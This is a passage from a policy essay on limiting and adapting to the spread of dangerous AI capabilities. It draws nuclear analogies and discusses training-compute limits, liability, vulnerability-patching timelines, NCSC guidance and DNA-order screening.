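A verified limit would still leave each country with its chips and engineers. Other governments would want to know how soon a country could produce a forbidden model if it broke the agreement. This resumption time would serve the same purpose as breakout time in nuclear agreements. Dividing the remaining training compute by the amount the country's chips can do in a day gives a rough estimate.

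The table does this for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The assumptions are that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year.

| H100s available | Time to train today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | 1 year | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 30 days | 10 days |
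| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

Resumption time shrinks even if a country buys no new chips. To keep it at a year, the country would have to cut the number of chips it could use for training by two-thirds every year. By contrast, Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal could stay at about a year as long as Iran kept to its limits on uranium and centrifuges.

A partly trained model shortens the time further, much as a stock of enriched uranium does. A country that had saved the weights from a run 80 per cent complete could finish it in 18 days with 32,000 chips. An agreement might therefore require developers to delete such weights, but inspectors could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

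Countries could also lengthen the time a breakout would take by breaking up their largest clusters of chips, as Iran disconnected centrifuges. But the same chips run the models people use every day, and no government would give up most of its data centres to reassure a rival. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips constantly, because monthly visits would be too rare when training takes only ten days.

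Equal rules would also leave China at a disadvantage. With about a seventh of America's new computing capacity, China might need more than two months for a run that the United States could finish in ten days. China could reasonably see such an agreement as a way to preserve America's lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

Unlike most other measures, a training limit would also restrain what later spread to everyone else, because nobody could publish or steal a more capable model if nobody had trained one. Better algorithms and longer reasoning would still let people do more with models below the limit, so negotiators would have to lower the limit over time.

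### Holders who are not states

All of these measures work only if a government knows whom to negotiate with or threaten. It can't make useful promises to an unknown person who has downloaded a model, or bomb that person's data centre.

Governments faced a similar problem when they uncovered A. Q. Khan's network. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It left each country's police and courts to identify and punish offenders.

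Criminal law can do something similar for AI, but it has to punish misuse rather than possession. No private person has a legitimate reason to own a nuclear weapon, whereas nearly everyone who downloads a model does so for harmless work. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the attacker uses. Legislators could add narrower offences, such as selling a model specially trained for attacks.

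Such laws deter people who think the police might catch them. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters more than the length of the sentence. Many hackers work from countries that won't hand them over, so these laws are less likely to deter them. Extradition agreements and joint investigations would probably do more than longer sentences, and they would also help against attacks made without AI.

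Civil liability works on businesses because they can be identified and have assets, and often insurance, to cover claims. International nuclear liability treaties generally make a plant's operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and require it to carry insurance. An AI law could place similar duties on the company that deploys a model. A hospital that had to pay for a model's mistakes would choose and test the model more carefully, and its insurer might require it to do so. A cloud host that shared responsibility for obvious misuse would have more reason to check its customers.

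The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, moves partly in this direction. It covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for defects.

Governments could also make developers liable for harm caused by models they publish. The threat of liability would influence developers before they publish, but it could discourage small developers whose models pose little danger. American courts would have little power over Chinese companies. The victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and the developer could argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with another developer's model.

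## How can the months before a capability spreads be used?

In the nuclear case, delay was valuable partly because governments changed their minds while they waited. Nobody can count on everyone who might download an AI model to do the same, so a few months' delay helps mainly if people use it to prepare.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner calls the months before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or create biological weapons, that some people will try, and that one attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to hold back the spread of such models indefinitely.

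Toner's argument depends on what a government is worried about. If it wants to follow the most capable models, it can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. If it fears a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid, monitoring gets harder every year because that ability keeps getting cheaper to develop. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

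The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. It can therefore be longer than the lag if forecasts or tests give warning before the first closed model comes out. Toner wants to start the buffer earlier through better forecasts and end it later through limited delays before developers publish models.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide how to use the months before a capability spreads. It describes a chain of events: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most policy on advanced AI concerns the first two steps. "Adaptation" means taking the spread as given and reducing the damage from the later steps.

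The table shows their three kinds of adaptation. The cyberattack examples are theirs, and the disease examples apply their scheme to measures Toner suggests.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | The initial harm | Using AI to find and fix software flaws | Protective equipment and broad vaccines |
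| Remedy | The wider damage | Backup power and rehearsed repairs | Fast production of new vaccines and treatments |

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, and then carry them out and measure whether they work. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments may have only months to act on AI hacking.

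### Early access for defenders

Toner recommends using the best models for defence before attackers have anything similar, as do Bernardi and colleagues. Anthropic began to do this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws, and by June they had found more than 10,000, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that Anthropic combined Glasswing with another access programme in October and created three tiers of access.

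The partners had a useful head start, getting access to Mythos Preview about six months before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to matching its hacking score in October.

Finding software flaws has proved much faster than fixing them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

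These figures leave out much of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own software without adding to the public record. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or developers may have fixed the important ones in time.

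Anthropic later gave a more favourable count, with confirmed fixes for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had identified in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two counts evidently measure different things, but even in the later one, about seven in eight vulnerabilities had no confirmed fix. Anthropic also reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A rich company can assign staff to its own problems, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

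### Can defenders fix flaws in time?

Once someone finds a flaw, the software's developer has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Researchers often give developers 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to use a 30-day period for the more serious flaws, starting in January 2027.

Installing fixes adds more time. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon found that once fixes were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8 per cent were still open after a year. These figures predate the recent surge in flaws found by AI, and they cover flaws that organisations had unusually good reason to fix.

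The table compares these times with lags of four and seven months, the low and high ends of the published estimates for hacking ability. It assumes that someone finds the flaw on the day the closed model comes out, and that the developer uses the whole disclosure period to write a fix.

| Time to write the fix | Time until half of the systems have it | With a four-month lag | With a seven-month lag |
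|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 145 days | About 3 weeks late | About 10 weeks early |
| 30 days | 85 days | About 5 weeks early | About 18 weeks early |

Shortening the disclosure period could therefore help a great deal, but only if developers can keep up. If they can't, publishing a flaw tells attackers about it before anyone has a fix. A fix can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Organisations that install the fix late may then be in more danger than they were before its release.

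Large suppliers are moving faster. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said some were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Defenders will also have to deal with flaws that only newer models can find. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five attacks that an unreleased model had devised against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Testing with a private model gives suppliers more time because the public lag has not yet begun. But a better model may soon find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders will have to repeat the work.

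### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC responded on 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency expects open-weight models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. It told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and gave them three priorities:

1. Disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet. Monitor the rest continuously and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)".
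2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, fix or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside.
3. Strengthen the rest of the network with better login security, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

Disconnecting systems, the first priority, is a good use of a short buffer because an organisation can do it without knowing which flaws they contain. The target of patching within hours is much harder to meet. Verizon's median patching time is 55 days, and a hospital can't simply install an update on equipment that is keeping patients alive.

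Based on the test, the agency thought the latest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of basic security standards, but could not reliably break into a well-defended organisation. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, it thought, though this helps only if someone is watching and can respond quickly.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

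*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains why David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers can make better use of AI than defenders for now. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as access to a machine, so it can keep trying without human help. Defence has no equally clear signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistaken defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve many defensive actions and answer for the result.

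This argument is convincing for automated responses to an attack in progress, but weaker for finding and fixing flaws beforehand, because developers can test a fix before releasing it. Defenders also have the advantage that they can examine their own source code and network plans, and a single fix from a large supplier can protect millions of customers. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and the NCSC recommend using AI to strengthen systems, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate responses. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

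Evidence from actual attacks does not settle the question. In September 2026 suppliers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported such a rise by late November, but Martin quotes it as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Basic security measures would still have helped against these attacks, but many organisations had not taken them.

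A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI argues that if both sides can find software flaws equally well, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as rare skills or help from an insider. Defenders who use the whole buffer period to secure software could therefore remain vulnerable to a bribed employee.

#### Small organisations

A small clinic may have no security staff, and giving it a powerful model would not change that. Its best protection is usually a supplier that fixes the software and installs updates automatically. Governments can help by paying for work on widely used open-source programs and by offering security services that small organisations can share. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

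Some clinics will still be too slow. Tested offline backups would let them restore their records after an attack, and paper procedures would let them treat patients in the meantime. Both count as remedies in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, and they work whichever model the attacker used.

### Screening DNA orders

Making a biological weapon requires physical work that a model can't do by itself. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialised companies. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can monitor misuse of a model that runs on local hardware. But a DNA company can see what a customer orders, even if the customer planned everything with a downloaded model.

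In screening, software compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks the customer's identity. If the sequence looks dangerous, staff ask what it is for and can refuse to make it.

Screening rules have long had gaps. An American framework from 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover privately funded purchases. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law in the EU.

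Much of the gene synthesis industry voluntarily screens orders and customers. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has estimated that its members, who agree to do this, account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. But a buyer could avoid this screening by using a company outside the group or a laboratory machine that makes DNA on site. Screening can also fail. In 2024 a team at MIT reported that 36 of 38 companies had shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test approved by the FBI.

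AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. A study led by Microsoft (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that some screening software missed many of these designs. The team made good use of a buffer by working with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work, although the team tested the designs only on computers and never made the proteins.

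A legal duty to screen would make evasion harder if it covered every seller and the makers of DNA machines, and if regulators tested compliance. It would not stop someone who got a pathogen from nature or stole one from a laboratory.

### When months are not enough

The lag could suddenly shrink if thieves published a closed model or a company released its best weights. Toner adds that a new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have to rely on measures already in place, such as backups and DNA screening, because it would be too late to start fixing software once a dangerous model had appeared.

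Some defences also take longer to prepare than the lag lasts. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after scientists published the virus's sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Governments therefore have to develop broad vaccines, store protective equipment and build vaccine factories well before a test shows that a model can help create a new disease. Toner recommends all of these measures but admits that rapid AI progress could still overwhelm such defences. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

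Delay is more valuable for harms with no good defence, and a developer has a stronger reason not to publish a model at all. But the greater value of delay does not make lasting control possible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was enormously costly, even with scarce uranium to guard.

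The most useful nuclear precedent here is the work of guarding materials and sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for better locks, fences and accounting at former Soviet nuclear sites, and helped move weapons-usable uranium out of vulnerable places. According to NTI, the number of countries holding at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1992 to 22. Governments can similarly guard collections of dangerous pathogens and control who buys synthetic DNA.

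The nuclear precedent offers much less guidance on living with a capability after it has spread. Governments built fallout shelters and missile defences, but no defence made the bomb harmless, so they concentrated on preventing its use. Defence can achieve more in software. If a hospital fixes a flaw before an attacker gets a capable model, the attacker can't use the model to exploit that flaw, however many copies of the model are in circulation.
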